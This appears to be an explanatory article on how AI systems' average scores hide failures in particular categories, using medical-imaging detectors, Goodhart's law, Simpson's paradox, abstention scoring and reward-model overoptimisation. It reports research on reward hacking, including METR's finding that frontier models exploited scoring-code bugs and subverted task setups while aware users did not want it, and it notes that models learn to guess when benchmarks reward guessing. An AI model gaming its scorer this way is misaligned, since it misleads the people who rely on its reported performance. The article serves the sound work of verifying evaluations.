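# How AI systems score well on average while failing in particular categories, and how verifiers can detect it

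## What a quality metric measures, and what counts as gaming it

A quality metric is a number that developers use to judge an AI system, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. It stands in for something harder to measure. Developers usually report it as an average over many cases, and they often train or select the system to raise it. The average can be high even when the system fails almost completely on one group of cases. The metric can also rise without any improvement in the work it stands for, which people call gaming the metric. Anyone who checks a reported score has to look for both problems and tell them apart.

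An early, well-documented case comes from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied the mistakes of a neural network that reproduced a well-known published detector. They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. One condition the network detected was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and makes the lung partly or fully collapse. Its overall area under the ROC curve (AUC) for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to what the original developers had reported. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

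A radiologist on the team reviewed the images the network got wrong and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. The radiologist then labeled which test images showed drains, and the team recomputed the score for each group. It was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax images, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients with drains.

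Drains are the treatment for pneumothorax, so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed and faces little further danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The network therefore did best on the patients who needed it least. Its flags were also more reliable for those patients, with 90% correct, compared with 60% for patients without drains. The researchers call the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that one label covers several distinct kinds of case and nobody has recorded which is which.

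That network belongs to an older generation, but newer work has found the same pattern. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports better results on images with drains in two X-ray collections; one of its classifiers had an AUC of 0.81 overall, 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to spot enlarged hearts and used a program to sort the test images into 15 groups without human labels. The classifier was about 90% accurate on most groups but below 60% on some. Splitting the same images by recorded facts such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low. Some of this difference may come from the method, since the sorting program used the classifier's own predictions and could group errors of one type together. Even so, a hospital that checked only age and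 sex would have missed those groups.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target quality | What the people running the system want | Finding patients whose collapsed lung nobody has treated |
| Proxy metric | The number they compute in its place, and use to train, tune, select or approve the system | Agreement with labels that come from old radiology reports |
| Aggregate score | One number that summarises a metric over all cases, usually a mean | 0.87 for pneumothorax as a whole |
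| Category | A subset of cases that share a stated property | Pneumothorax images without a drain |
| Slicing | Computing the metric separately for each category | 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without |
| Gate | An automatic check that an output must pass before release | A program that blocks an AI-written summary unless sources support 95% of its claims |
| Verifier | The person, team or program that checks whether a reported score reflects the target quality | The radiologist who went through the network's errors |

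The technical literature also calls a category a "slice" or a "subgroup".

Gaming means raising the proxy metric without raising the target quality, whether or not anyone intends to. Suppose a hospital compares ten detectors on old X-rays and buys the one with the highest overall score, which happens to be the best of the ten at recognising drains. This counts as gaming because the score went up but the hospital is no better at finding untreated patients.

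### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Both are slogans, and neither explains how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates all four with basketball:

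- Regressional: a metric is the goal plus some error, so picking the highest scores also picks the most flattering errors, as when a coach chooses by height alone and passes over a shorter, better player.
- Extremal: very high values of the metric occur in unusual conditions where its old relation to the goal no longer holds, and the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
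- Causal: the metric and the goal go together but the metric does not produce the goal, so acting on the metric leaves the goal where it was, as with someone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
- Adversarial: somebody with a different aim learns what the metric is and acts on it, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

In the regressional case, the metric is M = G + noise, where G is the goal. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a system that scores 10 points above average is, in expectation, only 5 points better than average on the goal. Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision, but its score will, on average, overstate how good it is.

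For that reason some people doubt that regressional Goodhart belongs on the list. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that height was an imperfect guide to basketball ability before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards, so nothing has collapsed. This seems right as a point about Goodhart's wording, but a verifier still has to care about the effect, because it makes the reported number too high.

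The damage depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same formula and finds that normally distributed error produces only a very weak form of the law. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are more likely than equally extreme values of the goal. Among the top scores, a higher metric then goes with a lower goal, so optimizing the metric harder does harm. A metric that is roughly right on most cases but far too generous on one category could have errors distributed this way, and the highest scorers would then tend to be the systems that produce many outputs in that category.

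The chest drain example is closest to the causal variant. Drains accompany the condition because doctors use them to treat it, so a network that gets better at spotting drains does not become more useful to doctors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same structure in language models. A reward model is a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may start using length as a cue, and a system tuned against it will then produce longer answers that are no better.

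### Three situations that look alike in a report

Suppose a report gives 90% accuracy overall and 60% in one category. Those results could have come about in three quite different ways, which need different remedies.

Often a system does badly on a category because the data gave it little to learn from, not because anyone optimised for the weakness. In the conference version of their hidden stratification study, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) produced such a weakness on purpose. They trained a network to sort small photographs into 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. When they instead gave a quarter of the mountain pictures a random wrong label, accuracy on mountains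 fell from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broad class fell by 5 points. Every run used the same training objective, and only the data differed.

Language models acquire weaknesses in the same way. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the evidence that average performance improves with scale while rare knowledge lags behind. This happens partly because a fact's expected contribution to training updates is proportional to how often the fact appears, so later updates from common material easily overwrite what the model learned about a rare one. In one medical study the survey cites, open-source models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases present, even when the prompt contained the relevant signs.

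This is not gaming, because the network really is accurate on seals and whales, and its overall score is high because it does most of the task well. Adding dolphin pictures would raise both the target quality and the metric, as expected when a metric still works. The mistake is to assume that a high average means high accuracy in every category. A verifier who calls this gaming will try to fix the metric when the system needs data. The signs of this kind of failure are a category with few examples, unreliable labels or faint visual features, and a weakness that existed before anyone tuned the system and that shrinks when developers add good examples.

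When categories overlap, a verifier can blame the wrong property for a failure. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounted for the overlap between breast density, race, age and type of finding in mammography. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality. Density and race had no significant association with misses, so a developer who had blamed density would have collected the wrong images.

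Training or selection can also make a category worse than it was, and a single report cannot show this. The verifier needs per-category scores on the same cases from before and after the optimisation. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) allows a comparison of this type. Kale and Bajwa put 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to five open models that take both images and text, with 432 positive and 432 negative cases for each of seven findings. HuatuoGPT-Vision, a model tuned for medicine, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces. Qwen2.5-VL, the general-purpose model it was built on, also detected none, so the tuning did not cause the failure, but it did not fix it either. Lingshu, another medical model built on the same base, detected 67%.

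The same results contain a case that looks more like real deterioration. The base model found 29% of the positive cases of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and HuatuoGPT-Vision found 12%, while overall accuracy rose slightly from 51.8% to 53.4%. When training has enlarged a weakness, a verifier should expect to see the average rise while the score in one category falls. The evidence here is only suggestive, because the share of positive cases found leaves out false alarms, and the tuned model may have raised fewer of those on healthy hearts. An enlarged weakness is also not always a sign of gaming. A system that gets slightly worse on one finding and makes large, real gains on six others has improved on balance, though its users may not want that trade.

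The chest-drain network's score of 0.87 probably depends partly on recognising drains, and whatever part does counts as gaming, even though nobody intended it. The 2019 and 2020 papers don't show how large that part is. Small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and radiologists often miss them too, so difficulty alone could explain some of the gap between treated and untreated cases. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives better evidence about the cause. It examines a known gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection, which was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains in the test images (p < 0.001) but not once the researchers gave both sexes the same proportion of drains (p > 0.1). They conclude that reliance on drains explains a large part of the difference. The result supports this, but patients with and without drains may also differ in other respects, such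 as the size of the collapse, and balancing the drains partly balances those too. Erasing the drain from an image and running the detector again would be a cleaner test.

Knowingly exploiting a metric is different again, and fairly new. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not consider adversarial Goodhart because the language models in its experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, but it warned that this could change, as it since has. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. METR argues that misunderstanding does not explain this, since the models show awareness that users do not want such behaviour and disavow it when asked.

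The disavowal shows that the model can represent what users want, but it is only weak evidence about why the model acted otherwise, because a model whose training favours agreeable answers would probably disavow cheating whatever the cause. Actions aimed at the scorer are stronger evidence of gaming. A verifier can also fix the bug in the scoring code, leave the task unchanged and run the same model again. A weakness caused by scarce data or earlier training will remain, but behaviour that depends on the bug should stop or change to exploit another bug.

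Gaming a metric, knowingly or not, requires a gain in the metric, so the failure that Kale and Bajwa found does not count. The base model always answered "no" when asked about pneumothorax, which scores 50% on a test that is half positive, the same as random guessing. The failure may at first look like knowing exploitation because the model was on average 97.6% confident in these answers, even though a simple classifier could recover the condition from its internal activations. The model's output therefore contradicted information it had, but this did not improve its score.

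## How an average can rise while a category gets worse

Accuracy, like any score that is a mean over cases, is a weighted sum of the scores in the separate categories. If w stands for a category's share of the cases and m for its score, the aggregate score M is

M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

where the shares add up to 1. A category with 1% of the cases can therefore never move the total by more than one percentage point, even if the system goes from perfect to useless there. Correlation measures for rankings do not, in general, split up this neatly.

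Suppose a test contains 900 ordinary cases and 100 rare ones. A system gets 98% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the rare ones right, so its total is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 40 = 92.2%. After its developers tune it, the two scores change to 99.5% and 30%, and the total rises to 92.55%. Anyone who sees only the total will conclude that the system got slightly better, but people with rare cases now get a wrong answer 70% of the time instead of 60%.

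The total rose because the ordinary cases count nine times as much as the rare ones. Their gain of 1.5 points adds 1.35 to the total, while the loss of 10 points on rare cases subtracts only 1. If rare cases had made up more than about 13% of the test, the same two changes would have lowered the total. So if rare cases make up 10% of the test but 20% of the real work, the tuning raises the test score by 0.35 points and lowers accuracy in use by 0.8 points.

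Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found a real case of an average rising while a category got worse. They tuned three open language models on questions about gender, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and then tested them on other attributes such as age, religion and physical appearance. The questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for social stereotypes. Half of its questions contain the answer, and the other half give too little information, so the right choice is "unknown" or similar.

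After tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the physical appearance questions rose from 62.8% to 65.7%. It fell from 57.6% to 43.3% on the half with too little information to answer, and rose from 68.0% to 88.2% on the other half. The other two models' totals also rose while their scores on the unanswerable half fell. The tuned Llama model may simply have become more likely to name a person, which helps when the text identifies one. But a stereotype benchmark is meant to detect models picking out a person without evidence, so the gain on one half doesn't make up for the loss on the other.

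### When the mix of cases changes too

So far the shares have stayed fixed. Between two reports they often change as well, because someone revises the test set or the users start asking different things. The change in M then has three parts:

change in M = sum of (old share × change in score) + sum of (old score × change in share) + sum of (change in share × change in score)

Social scientists call this the Kitagawa decomposition. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses it to separate changes in the mix of jobs from changes within jobs, and *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes similar splits for machine-learning performance.

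If the untuned system, which scores 98% on ordinary cases and 40% on rare ones, is run on a new test set with 950 ordinary cases and 50 rare ones, its total rises from 92.2% to 95.1%. The system has not changed, but this gain is eight times as large as the gain from tuning. A verifier who compares scores across two versions of a test should therefore ask for the category counts before asking about the system.

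A weakness of the split is that its result depends on whose shares it uses. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, studied this for a regression version of the method, which researchers use for questions such as whether two hospitals' death rates differ because of their patients or their care. They found that switching the reference group can reverse the conclusion, and that not all reversals are due to small samples, badly specified models or contrived numbers. In the tuning example, changes of +1.5 and −10 points produce a gain of 0.35 points with shares of 90% and 10%, but a loss of 4.25 points with equal shares. A claim that "quality improved after adjusting for the mix" therefore means little without the shares used in the adjustment.

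### Simpson's paradox

When two systems handle different mixes, one of them can be better in every category and still have the lower total.

| System | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 810 of 900 (90%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |
| Y | 475 of 500 (95%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 725 of 1,000 (72.5%) |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) traces similar observations back to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. The arithmetic contains no contradiction, and *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) shows why with a drawing. Each category is a line whose width is the number of cases and whose height is the number of successes, so its slope is the success rate. Both of Y's lines are steeper than X's. But X's total consists almost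 entirely of its long, steep line for easy cases, while half of Y's total comes from its flatter line for hard ones, so X's overall success rate is higher.

Yule's association paradox, listed in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025), is a milder version in which the totals differ although the results within each category don't. If two systems both get 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones right, but one is tested on X's mix (90% easy) and the other on Y's (50% easy), their totals are 90.5% and 72.5%, an 18-point gap even though the systems are equally good.

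Paraschou and her colleagues describe their result as Simpson's paradox, but it doesn't qualify, because scores on one half of the questions did improve. The paradox cannot occur when both systems answer every question on the same test. Each category then makes up the same share of the questions for both systems, so a system that wins in every category must win overall. The paradox requires different mixes of questions, which arise in logs from real use, in comparisons across test versions, and when a system chooses which questions to answer.

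The right comparison depends on why the mixes differ. Suppose a dispatcher sends hard requests to Y because Y handles them better. Difficulty then affects both which system gets a case and whether the answer is right, a structure that *De-paradox Tree* (2026) calls confounder imbalance. The totals mostly reflect the dispatcher's choices, so a buyer should compare X and Y within each category or on the same mix. On X's mix, Y would get 90.5% against X's 84%, and on Y's mix, X would get 60% against Y's 72.5%. These comparisons assume that the hard cases Y received were about as hard as those X received, but a buyer can't be sure of that from a dispatcher's logs.

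The best-known real example of this structure is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44.52% of the men who applied and 30.35% of the women, figures that *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) uses as a test case. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and comparing admission rates within departments removed most of women's apparent disadvantage.

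The totals are the right figures for someone who wants to know how many errors each system made. For example, a manager staffing a correction desk needs to know that Y produced 275 wrong answers and X produced 160. Y had the harder job, but that doesn't change the desk's workload.

The total is also the better guide when the system itself changes which category a case falls into. For example, an assistant that asks a clarifying question turns a vague request into a clear one. If requests are labelled "vague" or "clear" as they stood when each system answered, comparing the assistant with a rival within each category would hide the benefit of asking. A well-known case of the same error comes from medicine. Among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke die less often than those whose mothers do not. Smoking makes otherwise healthy babies light enough to join the category,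 where they are compared with babies who are light because of serious illness, so their death rate looks low even though smoking does not protect them. Categories for comparing systems should therefore be based on properties a case has before the system acts on it.

Splitting the data more finely does not settle which conclusion is right either. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* examines whether a conclusion could reverse again with each added variable, and gives a geometric method for constructing reversals. A verifier has to know what determined the mix of categories, which the table of results does not show.

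### Averaging over cases or over categories

An ordinary average, called a micro-average in machine learning, gives each case the same weight. *Text Classification Algorithms* (2019) describes a macro-average as giving each category the same weight, however many cases it has. In the tuning example, the micro-average rises from 92.2% to 92.55% while the macro-average falls from 69% to 64.75%, so developers who report only one can choose whether to show a gain or a loss.

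*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with a smaller gap. A classifier sorts 100 items into three classes and gets 80 right, but it finds only half the members of one class. Its micro-average is 80.0%, and its macro-average recall, the mean of the shares it finds in each class, is 74.4%.

The micro-average estimates how likely the next case is to go right, provided the test has the same mix as real use. The macro-average estimates the chance of success in a category drawn at random, which few users care about, but a rare category can change it noticeably. It also depends on how the cases are divided into categories. If the developers in the example split the ordinary cases into nine topics of 100 cases each, with 99.5% on every topic, the rare category loses four fifths of its weight in the macro-average, which becomes 92.55%, the same as the micro-average, even though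 no answer has changed.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro F1". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). One formula computes F1 for each class and averages the results, while the other averages precision and recall over the classes and then computes F1 from those averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently.

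Macro F1 can depend heavily on whether F1 is calculated before or after averaging across classes. In an extreme case, a dataset has 990 items of class A and 10 of class B, and a classifier labels one A item correctly and everything else B. It is right on 11 of the 1,000 items. Precision is 100% for A and recall is 100% for B, but A's recall and B's precision are close to zero. Averaging the two classes' F1 scores gives a macro F1 of about 1%. Averaging precision and recall across the classes first gives about 50% for each, and so a macro F1 of about 50%.

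### Counting or leaving out unanswered cases

Many systems can decline to answer, and their scores depend on whether declined questions are counted. Suppose the untuned system, which gets 922 of 1,000 questions right, now declines 80 of the 100 rare questions and answers the rest as before. It gets 882 ordinary and 8 rare questions right, which is 890 of the 920 it answers, or 96.7%. Its accuracy on the questions it answers has risen by 4.5 points, although no answer has improved and 32 right answers have been lost. Its accuracy over all 1,000 questions has fallen from 92.2% to 89%.

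This is again the effect of a changed mix, but here the system changes the mix itself. If it declined all the rare questions, its accuracy on answered questions would be 98% and the weak category would not appear in the report. *MKA* (2025) describes the extreme case of a poor model that answers one question correctly, skips the rest and receives a perfect score. To correct for this, the paper multiplies the score by coverage, the share of questions the model answers. When the score is plain accuracy, the product is the share of all questions answered correctly, so "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer.

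A system can exploit that rule too, by guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The older o4-mini scores higher if all questions count, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores much higher if only answered questions count. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most popular benchmarks count all questions, and that developers who select models by this rule end up with models that guess.

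Combining the two rates in one number can still reward guessing. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report the harmonic mean of the share right overall and the share right among answered questions. With C right answers out of A attempted and N in total, this F-score equals 2C/(N + A). One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds C/(N + A), half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. Wei and colleagues point out this incentive and suggest taking points off for errors instead.

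*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a simple version of such a penalty. The developer chooses a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ, and declining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ, so answering is better than declining only when p is greater than τ. The size of the penalty is a judgement about how much harm errors do, but in the OpenAI comparison gpt-5-thinking-mini wins under almost any penalty. If a right answer adds one point, it wins whenever a wrong answer subtracts more than about 0.04 points.

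Penalties for wrong answers can also make declining every question the best strategy. Kalai and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on SimpleQA. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three points or more, all four scored below zero, so a program that always declined would have scored higher. The researchers stated the penalty in each question. That makes the test fairer than a hidden penalty would, and the negative scores are good evidence of overconfidence.

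Declining is often the right thing to do, and a verifier can test whether it was. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained with a penalty for errors declined 154 problems from a mathematics benchmark. A version trained without the penalty got only 33.6% of those problems right, compared with 88.5% of the whole set, so the cautious model had declined problems it would probably have got wrong. With a penalty ten times as large, the model declined about a third of all problems, and the version without a penalty got 75.2% of those right. Whether that much caution is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be for the user.

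When declining is sometimes the correct answer, average accuracy combines two skills, answering correctly and recognizing when to decline. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, half the questions have no valid option. ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy, 54.1%, but it declined 68.6% of all questions and 63.0% of those with a valid option. These rates imply that about 37 of its 54 points came from declining correctly and only about 17 from choosing the right option. It answered about a third of the answerable questions correctly. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which almost never declined, answered well over half of them correctly but failed nearly all the questions with no valid option.

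*Dr. No* (2026) scores answerable and unanswerable questions separately and takes the harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. A test with only one kind of question lacks this protection. For example, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes 100 questions that a model should always decline, and a program that declined everything would get full marks on them.

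Leaving cases out can also make a comparison unfair to the system. Mistral 7B, one of the models that Paraschou and colleagues tested, often failed to reply in the required format before tuning. The published totals match a count that leaves those replies out. On physical appearance, they show a rise from 68.7% to 75.1%. Counting the unusable replies as wrong lowers the starting score to 64.1%. It also reduces the fall on the half with too little information from 11 points to about 8.

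### What the obvious repairs miss

Replacing the ordinary average with one that weights categories equally exposes a failing category well when there are two categories, but poorly when there are many. With 20 categories, 19 at 95% and one at 20%, the equal-weight average is 91.25%. If tuning then adds one point to each of the 19 and takes 15 points off the weak one, the average rises to 91.45%, even though the system now fails on 95% of the cases in that category. A harmonic mean is more sensitive to low scores and would be 80% before the tuning, but it does not show which category is responsible, and a single category at zero makes it zero.

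Reporting the worst-category score avoids the dilution, but that score is noisy because the lowest of many scores often belongs to a small category that scored low by chance. It also doesn't reflect how many people a category affects. Suppose one system gets 60% on a category that makes up 0.1% of cases, another gets 65% on a category that makes up 30%, and both get 95% on everything else. The second system has the higher worst-category score, even though it makes about 1,400 errors per 10,000 cases and the first makes about 500. The worst-category score would also stay the same if every other category slipped from 95% to 70%.

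The worst-category score also doesn't measure how much harm an error does. A developer can account for this by multiplying the number of errors in each category by the harm that one error does there. In the tuning example, the system makes 13.5 fewer errors on ordinary cases and 10 more on rare ones per 1,000 cases, so the tuning does harm overall if an error on a rare case is more than 1.35 times as harmful as one on an ordinary case. Harm is hard to estimate precisely and people can disagree about it, but a rough estimate is often enough to make the decision. If the rare cases are patients with untreated collapsed lungs and the ordinary ones are patients who already have a chest drain, the ratio is far above 1.35.

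## How optimisation finds the weak points of a metric

In the tuning example of the previous section, the average rose while the rare cases got worse because the numbers were chosen to show that it can happen. Whether it happens in practice depends on where the metric is wrong and how hard developers optimise against it. A useful starting point is the difference between the two scores,

g = proxy score − target score,

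where each score is an average over the system's outputs. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls this the proxy gap and uses it to compare three ways of optimising a language model. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, has almost the same name for it, and considers the evaluator the part of such a system most exposed to gaming because the system optimises it directly.

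The warning sign of over-optimisation is a proxy score that rises from one stage to the next while the target score falls. To detect this, a verifier needs a measure of the target that does not depend on the proxy, such as expert ratings of a sample of outputs. Gaming can also occur without this sign, because the target score may stay level while the proxy score rises.

The gap only makes sense if both scores use the same scale. Subtracting an expert score of 7 out of 10 from a program score of 80 out of 100 gives a meaningless number. Even on a shared scale, a large gap can be harmless. A program that scores every answer 0.1 too high has a gap of 0.1, but it ranks all answers correctly, so optimising against it does no damage. Wahi therefore suggests reporting how much the gap has grown since before the optimisation, along with both scores.

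An overall gap can also hide errors in one category. If the program overrates the 10% of answers on one topic by 0.27 and underrates all the others by 0.03, the overall gap is zero.

### Training, selecting and rewriting prompts

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training on a reward, the model writes several answers to each question and a scorer gives each one a number. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make above-average answers more likely. The next round starts from the changed model, so an exploit that first appeared in one answer in a thousand can appear in most answers after enough rounds.

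In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change, so the program can only return answers that the model would sometimes write anyway, but a larger n makes rare answers more likely to appear. An exploit with a 0.5% chance of appearing in any one answer has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers and a 99% chance in 1,000. A hospital that buys the highest-scoring of ten detectors is selecting in the same way, but among whole systems.

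Developers can also optimise a model's instructions without changing the model. A person or program proposes a change to the prompt, runs the system on a set of cases, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. In a production system that Wahi describes, another language model judged whether the system gave the right reasons for the defects it reported. One change to the prompt made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change. A prompt is easier to inspect than a model's weights, but a one-line change can affect every later answer in ways that someone reading the prompt may not foresee.

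These methods often act together. A new prompt can make an exploit more common, best-of-n sampling can then select answers that use it, and developers may later train the model on those answers.

Wahi's own numbers come from a calculation for an imaginary system with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies. Wahi ran no new experiments on language models.

| Output | How often the system produces it | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
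|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is nearly right about the common outputs and far too generous to the two rare ones. Best-of-n sampling against it gives these averages:

| Candidates | Proxy A | True quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
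| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With eight candidates, selection mostly picks output c, which really is the best. With 100, it mostly picks d and e, and the result is slightly worse than with no selection, although the proxy score is close to its maximum.

Proxy B overrates the most common output, so even choosing whichever of two candidates it scores higher lowers true quality from 0.31 to 0.18. Wahi also represents prompt changes with a simple formula that can shift the outputs in only one direction and by a limited amount. With proxy A, this limit protects true quality, which ends at 0.60, but with proxy B true quality ends at 0.04. The formula doesn't model real prompts, so the calculation can't show which method is riskier in practice. It does show that weak optimisation can do great harm when the scorer overrates something the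 system already does often.

### How far developers can push a metric

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as the target because it was cheaper than human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the large model. To put the scores on a common scale, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting model's answers averaged zero.

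They measured how far the optimisation had moved a language model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the model favours answers that the original would rarely have given. If d is the square root of the divergence, the target score R followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

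where α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the target peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. That makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better target scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Many developers add a penalty on KL divergence to prevent over-optimisation. In these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

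The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes over-optimisation in other methods, including direct preference optimisation, which trains on human choices without a separate reward model. Wahi cites an analysis of best-of-n and similar methods in which the target could rise and then fall, but could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

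The 2022 experiments left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

When K is small, the limit on divergence restricts the improvement. Once K exceeds about log M, the proxy contains too little information to guide further optimisation, and continuing to optimise risks exploiting its errors. Adding data helps only slowly because of the logarithm. If the improvement is proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the improvement by only about 40%.

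To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the target and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found each proxy's best result with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these best results, while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows that returns diminish sharply but gives little evidence for the exact formula. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. As in 2022, the target was a model's judgement, and human judges may behave differently.

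The formula also suggests a problem for small categories, which Aouad and colleagues did not test because they averaged over all their test prompts. Suppose 3,000 of the 300,000 comparisons concern one category, and the rest do little to improve the proxy's accuracy on it. The category supports a divergence of roughly log 3,000 = 8.0, while the whole set supports log 300,000 = 12.6. A developer who stops at the best point for the average would have optimised too far for that category.

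### Exploiting the scorer's mistakes in a category

A scorer may be wrong about a category because it had too little data on it, and optimisation can then make those errors much more common. Outputs d and e in Wahi's calculation are such a category. They make up 4% of ordinary outputs, so a developer who checks proxy A by hand on 100 random outputs will find about four large errors and may reasonably call it a good scorer. After selection from 100 candidates, d and e make up 98% of the outputs. The developer's check was accurate for the original system but gives almost no information about the optimised one.

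### Applying a shortcut that works for most cases

A system can learn a faulty shortcut even when the scorer judges every case correctly, as with a detector that looks for chest drains. Training and selection reward the shortcut because it works for most cases, and the system then applies it to cases where the shortcut fails.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for signs of such shortcuts in several public collections of images and text. For each collection, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models on data from some settings, such as four sets of chest X-rays, and tested them on data from a new setting. Models that were more accurate in the old settings were usually more accurate in the new one too, with a correlation of 0.86 for the X-rays. Many researchers had taken such correlations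 as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare.

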